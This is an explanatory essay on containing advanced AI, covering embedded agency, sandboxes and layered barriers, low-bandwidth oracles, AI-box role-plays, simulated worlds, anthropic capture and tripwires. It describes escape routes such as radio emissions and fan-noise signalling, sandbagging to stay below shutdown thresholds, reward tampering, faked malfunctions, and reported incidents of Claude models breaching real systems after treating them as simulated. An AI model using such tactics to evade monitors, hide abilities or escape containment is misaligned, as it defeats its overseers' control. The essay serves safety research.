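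V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is the state of the agent at time *t*, ρ gives the probability that the environment will produce that state, *u* is a utility function and γₜ is the weight given to time *t*. The formula contains no actions. The only choice is the programmers' choice of the initial program π₁, which must fit within a fixed length.

They illustrate this with a grid of cells that change by simple rules. The agent is a patch of the grid, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is the one that keeps the heart intact longest on average. The patch may drift or merge with its surroundings, and after a few steps the agent may no longer have a definite boundary.

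Orseau and Ring's definition removes both forms of the Cartesian boundary, but it depends on ρ, the universe we live in, and they admitted that they had little insight into ρ. Soares objects that ρ must already contain the designer's beliefs about the world, so the definition does little to explain how an embedded agent could form such beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the definition still relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it.

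Soares divides the missing theory of learning, which he calls *naturalized induction*, into three questions. The first is which possible worlds should count, given that most programs do not contain the agent and nobody has defined exactly what it means for one to contain it. The second is how to score the agent's predictions when it may build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. The third is how much weight each world should have. He adds that if the designers want diamonds, they must be able to find the diamonds in whatever model of physics the agent develops, even if that model has no atoms in the usual sense. Soares leaves all of these problems open.

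Choosing an action also becomes harder once an agent can reason about itself as part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. If the agent is already certain that it will take the $5, the probability of its taking the $10 is zero, and the usual formula for the value of taking the $10 divides zero by zero. An agent that works by logical proof always takes the $5, given enough time to search for proofs. It looks for a proof of the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0", and takes the $5 if it finds one. If a proof exists, the agent takes the $5 and gets 5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, it can then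 prove the statement itself. AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its own action as a free input from outside the world.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions and its observations by the same rules. In one very simple environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never converges on this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. A corrected version learns every deterministic environment in the class they consider.

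Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which uses a reflective oracle. This is a mathematical source of answers about what programs will do, including programs that consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. It is unrelated to question-answering oracles. An agent with access to a reflective oracle can treat other agents like itself as ordinary parts of the environment. Ordinary AIXI cannot, because an environment that contains a second AIXI falls outside the set it considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes. But reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) covers a different approach, which starts from cases where the true environment is not among the agent's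 hypotheses.

People are embedded agents and manage without a theory of embedded agency. But a designer who wants to prove how a self-aware system will behave in its container has no accepted definition of the best behaviour for such a system, and most existing proofs concern agents like Alexei.

### Reward as a number and reward as a record

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a very capable oracle, and their argument doesn't require it to be ignorant of itself. But in their diagrams they make the designer's assumption that the oracle affects its reward only by choosing an output. They draw each possible output as an arrow to a state with a reward attached.

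The reward that the diagrams show as a number is, in a machine, a record in memory. A program computes the score and writes it there, and the learning process reads it. Another program, a faulty component or a person could change the record without making the answer any more accurate, and the diagrams have no arrow for such a change. Step 3 of the Mario example is such a change, since the AGI gets its enormous score by writing to the score field instead of playing well.

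Armstrong and O'Rourke address part of the gap by stating conditions. The counterfactual oracle needs a perfect box and an automated scoring system that nobody can manipulate. If the oracle could reach the scoring record, its best answer would instead be whichever one changed that record most.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a design, due to Daniel Dewey, that would remove the agent's motive to tamper with its reward device. The agent uses the device's own standard to judge the expected outcome of each plan before acting, instead of trying to make the device produce a high number. Under that standard, a plan to tamper with the device looks bad because it does not bring about what the standard measures. The designers must still specify the standard. If it refers to what humans want, for example, the agent might be motivated to change humans so that they are easier to satisfy.

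### Systems trained on human text

AIXI's ignorance of itself comes from the form of its hypotheses. A language model has no such fixed form. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Training adjusts the numbers in a network to improve these predictions, and the network can come to represent whatever helps. The text describes computers and the people who run them, as well as AI systems and how engineers train them, test them and switch them off. To predict these passages well, a model needs some representation of a program that runs on a server, produces answers for people to read and stops when somebody deletes it.

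The model must still connect that description with itself. It can read about language models without recognising that it is one, just as a person can read about an illness without realising that they have it. But the network's design does not prevent the connection, and one sentence in a prompt can supply it. A language model may be badly wrong about its own hardware, or fail to use what it knows, but further evidence can correct it. AIXI's equation includes no hypothesis that such evidence could support.

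## Physical and informational boxes

Most designers of boxes try to remove the means of escape, so that it does not matter what the system knows about its box. A language model might, for example, be able to describe the server it runs on but have no way of leaving it.

In his summary of Bostrom's book, Danaher describes an AI system as having sensors that take in information, a processor that works on it and actuators through which the system acts. Physical containment encloses the hardware and leaves the system only the actuators its overseers have chosen. Informational containment restricts what information flows in and out, whatever device carries it.

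### Barriers around the machine

The simplest physical measure is to give the system no robotic arm or other device that can move things. An *air gap* means that no cable or wireless link connects its computers to any outside network. A *Faraday cage* is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, including those that electronic circuits give off as they work.

Physical and informational boxes are meant to make a system unable to escape, so knowing how they are built helps it only if the builders missed something. A well-informed system would then find the gap sooner. Bostrom thought such gaps likely enough that a physical box might give its owners a false sense of security. Danaher illustrates this by asking how many readers had thought of radio waves as a way out before he mentioned them.

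Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted physical barriers to be "dumb" and inert. A concrete wall does nothing and makes no decisions, so nobody can turn it to another use, and nothing the contained system learns about the wall can change how the wall behaves. But the system might deceive or take control of an automated guard with its own sensors, software and weapons. The guard would then serve as the manipulator that the designers had been careful to leave out.

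Software barriers are less inert, since they are programs themselves. Babcock and colleagues group the existing tools by how they work:

| Barrier | How it works |
|---|---|
| Language-based sandbox | The programming language prevents a program from introducing new code or touching memory outside its own |
| Process sandbox | The operating system disables most of its services for a program before any risky code runs |
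| Virtual machine | Features of the processor keep a complete guest operating system separate from the host |
| Instruction-level emulation | Software imitates the processor one instruction at a time, which is very slow |

In principle, each of these also relies on incapacity, since a program cannot use a service that the operating system has disabled. But Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could contain a system more intelligent than humans. If a product has an undiscovered flaw, its safety depends partly on the system not finding that flaw. Manuals or source code would help the system look, so the researchers also wanted to withhold them.

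None of the tools was designed to contain an AGI. An AGI would probably run on many connected computers, and Babcock and colleagues expected each computer to need both an untrusted AGI process and a more privileged program to enforce the rules. Graphics processors, on which most machine learning runs, make this harder because their drivers are complicated and need direct access to the hardware.

### What a container must do

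The container requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem* include the following:

- The system exchanges information with the outside only through defined inputs and outputs.
- The same inputs always produce the same outputs, so that developers can repeat a run.
- The system cannot store anything that persists from one test to the next.
- It cannot tamper with the test environment.
- It cannot remove its tripwires.
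- It cannot inspect those tripwires in detail.

An air gap is not enough because it meets only part of the first of the six requirements. Only the ban on inspecting tripwires relies on the system's ignorance. The other five requirements would be just as useful if the system had read the list.

Since any single barrier may have a flaw, Babcock and colleagues proposed nesting several, an approach known as defence in depth. The system could not probe an outer barrier until it had broken all those inside it. Intrusion detection, preferably in the outer layers, would let the developers shut the system down after a partial breach.

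The layers should also be of different kinds. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a flaw that the system can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three barriers fail is 1 in 1,000. If the barriers are copies of the same product, they share any flaw, and the chance is still 1 in 10. Babcock and colleagues therefore advised combining tools from different categories. They also advised having many independent experts review the result, because people are poor at finding holes in their own security systems. Turchin (2021) later modelled a multilevel box on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, starting with a fail-safe design for the AI itself and limits on its capabilities. He treated confinement as an additional measure that could stop some treacherous systems but would not solve the whole problem.

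How many layers developers use will depend on how much inconvenience they accept. Babcock and colleagues distinguished three grades:

- *Light containment* is cheap and easy to set up, such as a firewall, a software sandbox or an ordinary virtual machine. It suits groups that do not think they have an AGI and want to keep one from escaping before they notice that they have made it.
- *Medium containment* may raise costs but keeps them within the same order of magnitude. Examples are specialised hardware, instruction-level emulation and outside supervisors who practise with realistic drills.
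- *Heavy containment* requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get around it. One example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Another is a data centre in a very inaccessible place.

They thought earlier writers had concentrated on heavy containment, which a laboratory racing its competitors is unlikely to adopt because it would fall behind. The grades therefore sort measures by how much they burden the laboratory and how much confidence they provide, not by what the system knows. One of their medium measures, preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers, depends on keeping the system ignorant, while an ordinary firewall depends on the system being unable to get past it.

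### Short answers and resets

People have to read a boxed system's output, and Bostrom regarded these gatekeepers as a weak point. Informational measures limit how much information the system can send them.

*Throttling* limits how much information the system may send. An answer of *n* bits can be any of 2ⁿ messages, so a single yes-or-no answer has two possibilities, but a series of 20 has 1,048,576. Limiting the size of each answer is therefore of little use without also limiting the number of answers. Yampolskiy's confinement proposals included allowing only yes-or-no questions. In the heavy version of throttling that Babcock and colleagues describe, the system answers a small number of these questions, and a secure process shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, so the system does not control the order in which people read them. Throttling makes the system unable to exceed the limit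 even if it knows what the limit is, though a system that knows can choose its few bits more carefully.

A ban on long conversations works partly by limiting what the system learns about the person it is talking to. It also gives that person little time to become attached to the system or start trusting it. The system may know about the ban and still be unable to extend the conversation. But the ban keeps less information from a system that already knows a great deal about human psychology.

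A *reset* restores the system to a saved state after each question. The system cannot remember earlier questions, so it cannot build a plan on what it learned from them, even if it knows about the resets. That knowledge may, however, allow it to work out what an identical copy would have answered yesterday, and a person who pastes yesterday's answer into today's question undoes the reset. Resets also leave the system's goals unchanged, so a system with goals for next year can still choose its one answer to advance them.

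### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke developed throttling into a complete design. In their worst-case model, one of the oracle's possible outputs is a message *e* that leads to its release. The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a list *L* = {*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₘ} that its designers have made sure excludes *e*, so it cannot send *e* even though it would still prefer to.

In the extreme case, *L* contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and allow every shorter message. This is riskier than reading through a short list, because it relies on the estimate being right for messages that nobody has examined.

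The list is half of the question, and the reward function is the other half. Suppose *L* is a list of companies and the overseers want to know which share price will perform best over the next week. They act on the oracle's answer *o*, wait a week and pay the reward

R(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

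The overseers can tell the oracle this formula, or leave a sufficiently intelligent oracle to work out what they want. They can also base the reward on a subjective judgement. For example, they might ask which of several research projects is most likely to succeed, fund the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. To do well, the oracle must predict how its overseers will judge the two projects. The design therefore works better if the oracle knows a lot about the people outside the box, which many other measures try to prevent.

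#### Why the reward must be episodic

The list makes each answer safe on its own. But an oracle that also cared about rewards from later questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require *episodic reward*, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its present answer. The list does not enforce this indifference to later rewards. An oracle that cared about them still could not send *e*, but it could pick whichever permitted answer best served its plans, even if it was false.

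#### Which questions to ask

People read the answer before the reward is settled, so the answer can affect the event it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a reward *top answer preserving* if

arg max E[R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅] = arg max E[R(*o*′)],

where both maxima run over the answers *o*′ in *L*, and ∅ is a blank answer, which *L* must also contain. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle had said nothing. The right side is the answer that scores best when people read it.

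For example, suppose that without any prediction share A would rise by 5% and share B by 3%. If naming a share adds one percentage point to its rise, B reaches only 4% when the oracle names it. A remains the only correct answer, and the question is top answer preserving. If naming a share adds four points, B reaches 7% and beats A. Whichever share the oracle names will then rise more, so the oracle is choosing the winner rather than predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions like this as the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

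#### Two safe halves

Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each reply would come from a safe list, but people would read the two together as a 10-bit message, and the designers' confidence doesn't extend to any of the 1,024 combined messages. In the design's notation, *L* × *L* may be unsafe even if *L* is safe.

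Whether this matters depends on when the overseers can score the first answer. For example, engineers looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 segments could ask the first oracle to name a block of 32 segments, then test that block. They could reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second for the exact segment, so the first would have nothing to gain from the second's answer.

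Now suppose that chemists need one of 32 catalysts and one of 32 solvents, and that neither works without the right partner, so they cannot score the first answer until they have the second. Neither reward has been decided when people read the combined message, so both oracles would gain if it led to their release, and each has a reason to supply half of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break down into parts that people can check one at a time.

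### The AI-box role-plays

In the low-bandwidth design, a human reads a few bits of output, but the best-known informal evidence about boxes concerns a human and a boxed system talking freely for hours.

In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat with one of them as the gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper if he failed. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. The only rules in these games were secrecy and a minimum length of two hours.

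Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules after the second game. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking until the time is up. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs within the game, so a claimed cure for cancer works if the AI player says it does. Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by saying that anyone who read the winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them.

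*AI-Box Experiment* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him up to $5,000, winning the first and losing the other two. Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, then rewriting rules he found lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a two-hour game in which the gatekeeper gave in. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. One commenter there claimed never to have lost as gatekeeper, and another planned to answer every offer with the same refusal and be bored for two hours.

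Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded, so his opponents were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether a machine could use the winning arguments or whether they depended on the situation being a game. A gatekeeper who gives in during the game loses money at most, while one guarding a real system might be risking many lives. But a real gatekeeper might also have to hold out for years, against something more persuasive than a human player.

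The games count against the claim that a determined person will always refuse to let the AI out. Both players know that the AI is in a box and wants to get out, so the result doesn't depend on either of them being unaware of the containment. Unlike the inert barrier that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred, a gatekeeper can decide to open the box.

### The undecidability result

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use computability theory to argue that gatekeepers cannot have a program that determines in every case whether a contained system is safe to release. They had circulated a version of the proof since 2016.

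It starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always correctly reported whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm humans.
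2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if *T* stops. It therefore harms humans if *T* stops, and otherwise does not.
4. By applying the checker to HaltHarm, one could find out whether any program *T* stops on any input *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

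Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that the system can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available. They call a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no single algorithm can do this in every case.

The proof does not depend on what the contained system knows. HaltHarm has no goals, no model of the world and no representation of the checker. Keeping a system ignorant of its containment would therefore not avoid the result.

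*On Controllability of AI* (2020) considers powerful AI uncontainable, but notes that the impossibility proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* concerns arbitrary programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge bases its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) on this point. The response argues that mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers only need to understand the particular program they are building, and they have already verified an operating system in this way. They could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

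Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answers that such problems are not arbitrary either, and that even a very capable system would run only programs likely to finish and to help. This answer is weaker for systems that write and run new software, because their designers do not choose those programs in advance. Designers can still guarantee that every program stops by imposing a time limit, but they must then work out whether a program does harm before the limit is reached.

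Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result for arbitrary AI models but point out that designers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They recommend building the guarantee into the architecture, including a guarantee that the system always halts, instead of trying to check a finished model. So far this is a plan for building new systems, and it does not certify any that developers have already trained by other means.

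Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate checkers, whose error rate may be very small but never zero. CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict. A complex program can have unintended consequences even when nothing in computability theory prevents its designers from foreseeing them. The low-bandwidth oracle avoids the need for a general checker because its designers only have to judge the answers on its list, without predicting what the program will compute.

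## Simulated worlds and doubt about being watched

Overseers can also run a system in a simulated world on their own computers, where it can act freely and its actions do no harm. They watch what it does and stop it if it tries to dominate that world.

The virtual world is both a barrier and a test. It is a barrier because the laws of the simulation include no action that reaches the outside. The test works only if the system mistakes the simulation for the real world. A system that makes this mistake will seize power in the simulation if it would seize power in the real world, but one that knows it is in a simulation may wait.

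### Chalmers's leakproof world

In the 2009 talk described in *the leakproof singularity*, Chalmers presented virtual worlds as the safest route to machines more intelligent than humans. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that takes people out of a simulated world. His 2010 paper kept the rule but judged a perfectly leakproof world impossible or at least pointless, for these reasons:

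1. A system that has no effect on humans is of no use to them. At the very least, they have to observe it.
2. Observing a virtual world lets information out of it, and that information can influence the observers.
3. The observers are able to release the system, for example by connecting it to the internet, and many of its benefits may depend on their doing so.
4. A system far more intelligent than humans that understood their psychology could work out what would persuade them. It would not need a conversation, since it could simply behave in a suitable way while they watched.
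5. The observers would therefore have to stop information about themselves from getting in. But they designed the world, and its design is evidence about them.

Bostrom's book extends the second step to observers who never read a message. They might see only the system's power consumption, its memory use, or the traces it leaves after a shutdown. A system that expected to be observed this way could "malfunction" in whatever way made people most likely to switch it on again.

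Hiding the designers would not remove the danger either. Chalmers thought that a sufficiently intelligent system might plan its exit on the possibility that somebody had designed its world. Such a system could plan this without discovering that it is contained, as long as it found the possibility worth acting on.

Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, which he thought people could probably observe for a while without losing control. In one version, the world would have a simple physics and the minds would run as separate processes, as in many video games. A system that examined its own simulated body would find no brain, and Chalmers expected it to become a Cartesian dualist. It would be roughly correct, because its mind would run outside the physics it could study. This arrangement would make it harder for the system to improve itself, but the missing brain would also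 be a strong clue that its world was simulated.

Chalmers also wrote that switching the simulation off entirely would be a form of genocide if the systems inside were conscious. He suggested slowing the simulation's clock instead, which would give people time to work on other systems.

### What the system must know to be useful

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom faced a more practical difficulty in their 2012 paper on oracles. The system has to know enough to answer its overseers' questions, and how much it needs to know depends on what they ask.

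A crude simulated world may be enough for technical questions. A system that designs bridges needs to know about loads and materials, but its world could leave out politics, history and most of human behaviour. To answer social questions, such as how people would respond to a new tax, the system needs detailed knowledge of humans. It can also infer from that knowledge that humans might well put a powerful machine in a fake world to see what it did.

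The crude simulated world is safer, but Bostrom's doubts about restricting a system's data apply to it as well. A superintelligence might learn about its makers from the design choices in its source code, or from how long its hardware takes to access different parts of memory. In his most extreme case, it starts from possible laws of physics and works out what planets, life and societies they would produce, and then how those societies would try to control their machines. This is speculation, and nobody has shown that a system could infer this much from so little data.

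The social case is simpler because the overseers themselves supply the revealing facts. Chalmers warned that a very intelligent system with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology. Developers who train a language model on such texts break the leakproof condition before they build the virtual world.

### Nested worlds

If the overseers cannot deceive the system, they may still be able to leave it in doubt about whether it is in a simulation. They train it in a small simulation, then release it into a larger one that looks like the outside world, and repeat this several times. When they deploy it in the real world, it may suspect that this is another layer. The design relies on this uncertainty, so the system can know the whole scheme as long as it cannot tell which layer it is in.

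How closely simulated deployments resemble real ones matters much more to a system's doubt about being watched than how many simulations there are. Suppose the overseers run 999 simulated deployments for each real one. If all 1,000 look the same from inside, the system should put the probability of being in a simulation at 99.9%. But if it then sees something 100,000 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, the odds of simulation fall from 999:1 to 999:100,000, a probability of about 1%.

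*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have plenty of evidence for telling the real world from a simulation. The real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. It also reacts in ways that are hard to fake. If a superintelligence made a clever trade on the stock market, human traders might respond with a billion trades over the next day. The overseers could easily invent a billion trades, but not ones that showed how human markets respond to a superintelligent trader.

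This is a strong objection to worlds that human developers build, at least if the system can look for such evidence, but a much weaker one to those of simulators far more advanced than the system they simulate.

### Anthropic capture

Bostrom's proposal, *anthropic capture*, concerns these more advanced simulators. A system that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in the way it expects the simulators to reward, even if none exist. His book treats this as a complication of incentive methods, while *Superintelligence 13* lists it as a separate capability control method.

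The reason for giving simulators any weight comes from Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*. Let *p* be the probability that a civilisation like ours survives to become technologically mature, *f* the fraction of mature civilisations that simulate their ancestors, and *N* the average number of such simulations that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

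*pfN* / (*pfN* + 1).

With *p* = 0.1, *f* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000,000, *pfN* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. If only one mature civilisation in ten million runs simulations, *pfN* falls to 0.01 and the share falls to about 1%. Since nobody knows *f*, Bostrom concluded only that either *p* is close to zero, or *f* is, or we are almost certainly simulated. He thought it reasonable to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three.

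In the 2014 book he applied this to machines. An early superintelligence that uses a small part of one planet's resources would take much less computing power to simulate than one that has spread across galaxies. Mature civilisations could therefore simulate a great many early ones, and a system that finds itself at that stage should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation.

Whether this doubt restrains the system depends on its goals. Suppose a system wants a single reward token and assigns probability *s* to being in a simulation. Suppose also that cooperation brings the token with probability 0.9 in either kind of world, while rebellion always succeeds in the real world and always fails in a simulation. Rebellion then brings the token with probability 1 − *s*, so the system cooperates whenever *s* is above 0.1. At *s* = 1/3, rebellion has only a two-thirds chance of bringing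 the token, so the system cooperates even though it would certainly win a real rebellion.

A system that wants as many paperclips as possible could make 10²⁰ of them by taking over the real world, but only a million by cooperating, whether its world is real or simulated. Even if it thinks its world has only a one-in-a-million chance of being real, it expects 10¹⁴ paperclips from a takeover and 10⁶ from cooperation. It rebels because nearly everything it could gain depends on its world being real. Bostrom therefore expected anthropic capture to work only on systems that need few resources to satisfy their goals.

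The designers would have to install such a goal, but boxing was supposed to help people who could not be sure what goals they had installed. The system must also value what the simulators can give it, and simulated tokens would be worthless to a system that wants only real ones.

#### What the simulators would reward

The token example also depends on the simulators rewarding cooperation with humans. If they were just as likely to reward rebellion, the simulated worlds would give the system no reason to prefer either choice. The system would then decide by what happens in the real world, where rebellion has a slightly better outcome for it.

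If Anyone Builds It makes this objection in a footnote. A superintelligence might worry a little about simulators beyond the universe, but it has no particular reason to think they care how it treats humans. For all it knows, an alien might be upset if it does not kill the humans. Bostrom similarly thought in 2001 that the simulation hypothesis should have little effect on how simulated humans behave, because they have so little insight into the simulators' motives.

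He did describe one possible constraint. If simulators can themselves be simulated, everyone above the lowest level faces possible sanctions from a deeper level and may behave accordingly. But this doesn't mean that anyone at any level rewards kindness to the beings who built an AI.

Nested worlds and anthropic capture therefore have opposite weaknesses. Developers who nest their own worlds can show the system what they reward in the inner layers, but they probably cannot make the outer layers convincing. In anthropic capture, the supposed simulator is a mature civilisation that could fill in details whenever somebody looked and edit the memory of anyone who noticed a mistake, as Bostrom suggested, but nobody can tell the system what that civilisation wants. Neither proposal offers both a convincing simulation and known rewards, so it would be a mistake to assume both.

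Sources also differ on whether this kind of doubt helps the overseers. Bostrom's book suggests it might make incentive methods more workable than they first appear, while Danaher's summary for IEET suggests it might make them less workable. Both are possible, because a system that doubts its overseers are real may fear whoever is behind them, or it may stop relying on the overseers' promises.

### Taking the real world for a test

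All of these designs assume that a system will behave better if it thinks it is in a simulation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models did harm after being wrongly told that they were in one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which made up three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The model's task in these exercises was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

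The three models involved explained their targets differently in their written reasoning:

- *Claude Opus 4.7*, in four runs, took a real company for the fictional one of the same name. In all four it eventually recognised that the company's system was real. In two it then reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
- *Claude Mythos 5* noted early on that its planned action would be a real attack, and wrong, if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the authorities behind some genuine security certificates. Its code ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners installed it, the model took them for scripted actors.
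- *An internal research model* treated the real machines it reached as simulated for most of its run. It later noticed that one it had compromised had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

Mythos 5 counts somewhat against the claim that an AI will easily recognise the real world, because it took genuine evidence that its environment was real as proof that it was fake. However, it was not a superintelligence, and its prompt had already given it the conclusion. Realistic tests also make the real world harder to recognise. Anthropic pointed out that such exercises often include lifelike details, so a lifelike target is not a clear sign that the target is real.

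It is uncertain how far the models believed what they wrote. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a commentary on the company's later assessment, quotes Anthropic's admission that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". That assessment also drew on repeated sampling from the transcripts and analysis of the models' activations. It added recklessness as a cause, meaning a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic had by then found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached outside systems after the same false assurance.

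In anthropic capture, the imagined simulators reward restraint, but the testers in these exercises rewarded breaking in, so believing that the world was simulated made attacking seem permissible to the models. Even a well-meaning system could go wrong in this way. If it values a successful exercise at 1 and a real attack at −1,000, it will attack once it is more than about 99.9% sure that its target is simulated, and a confident statement in its prompt might be enough to convince it. A system with hostile goals, by contrast, misbehaves when it thinks a test is *unlikely* enough. Overseers who try to restrain a hostile system by convincing it that its world is simulated may therefore make a harmless one dangerous.

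Opus 4.7 was different because it eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Correcting its belief about where it was would not have been enough to stop it.

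## Tripwires, honeypots and test questions

A tripwire stops a system that does something dangerous, whatever the system believes about where it is. In Anthropic's incidents, a tripwire on connections outside the fictional network could have halted the models even though their prompt described the environment as simulated. Bostrom's book describes a tripwire as a diagnostic test that may run without the system's knowledge. *Tripwire*, a 2024 entry by plex and Dakara on the forum LessWrong, limits the term to checks for misalignment, but Bostrom's version can also stop a well-meaning system that has become too capable.

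### Behaviour, ability and content

Bostrom sorted tripwires by what they watch, and Danaher's summary for IEET gives examples of each kind.

*Behavioural tripwires* are detectors around a boxed system that react to attempts to get out, such as a radio transmission. They depend on the system not knowing which routes have detectors. If it learns that the overseers monitor radio signals but not the sound of its cooling fans, it can send a message by changing that sound. Detectors on every route would work without secrecy, but overseers who could list every route could probably block most of them instead. The detectors must also be fast, because one that takes a minute to respond can't stop a message that takes a second to send.

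*Ability tripwires* are regular tests of what the system can do. The overseers shut it down if a new ability appears, if a skill improves suspiciously fast or if a score comes close to a set limit. If the limit is 60 points on a test of breaking into computers, and the system's monthly scores have been 30, 41 and 52, a system that knows about the limit and wants to keep running has a reason to score 55 from then on. The tripwire therefore works only if the system doesn't know that a high score will get it shut down, though it may know that it is taking a test. Claude 3.7 planned its wrong answers on the biology test because it had read what a high score would lead to. Because a system can hide a skill but can't fake one, an alarm is much better evidence that the system has a skill than the lack of an alarm is that it doesn't.

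*Content tripwires* monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final values. They work only if the system either doesn't know which internal signs the overseers look for or can't control those signs, as a patient can't choose his pulse rate even when he knows a doctor is measuring it.

Some automatic stops need no secrecy. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 13* suggested programming an AI to halt and wait for instructions once it was 99.95% sure it had improved its objective by at least 1%. The programmers could then see where it was heading before it had gone far. The AI can know about this stop because stopping is part of its goal. But the reader admitted that the AI might expect further requests and prepare for them. The proposal therefore depends on the AI caring only about the current 1% improvement.

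### A model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that developers call the *chain of thought*. The most widely used content tripwire today is an automated monitor that checks this text and can raise an alarm if, for example, the model writes that it is going to cheat.

In early 2026 this worked even on models that had been told about the monitor, because they had little control over their written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. They gave models instructions about how to reason, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time. One model that was told to avoid the word "XOR" used it, wrote "oops" and then used it four more times. Telling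 the models they were being monitored raised their success rate by at most four percentage points.

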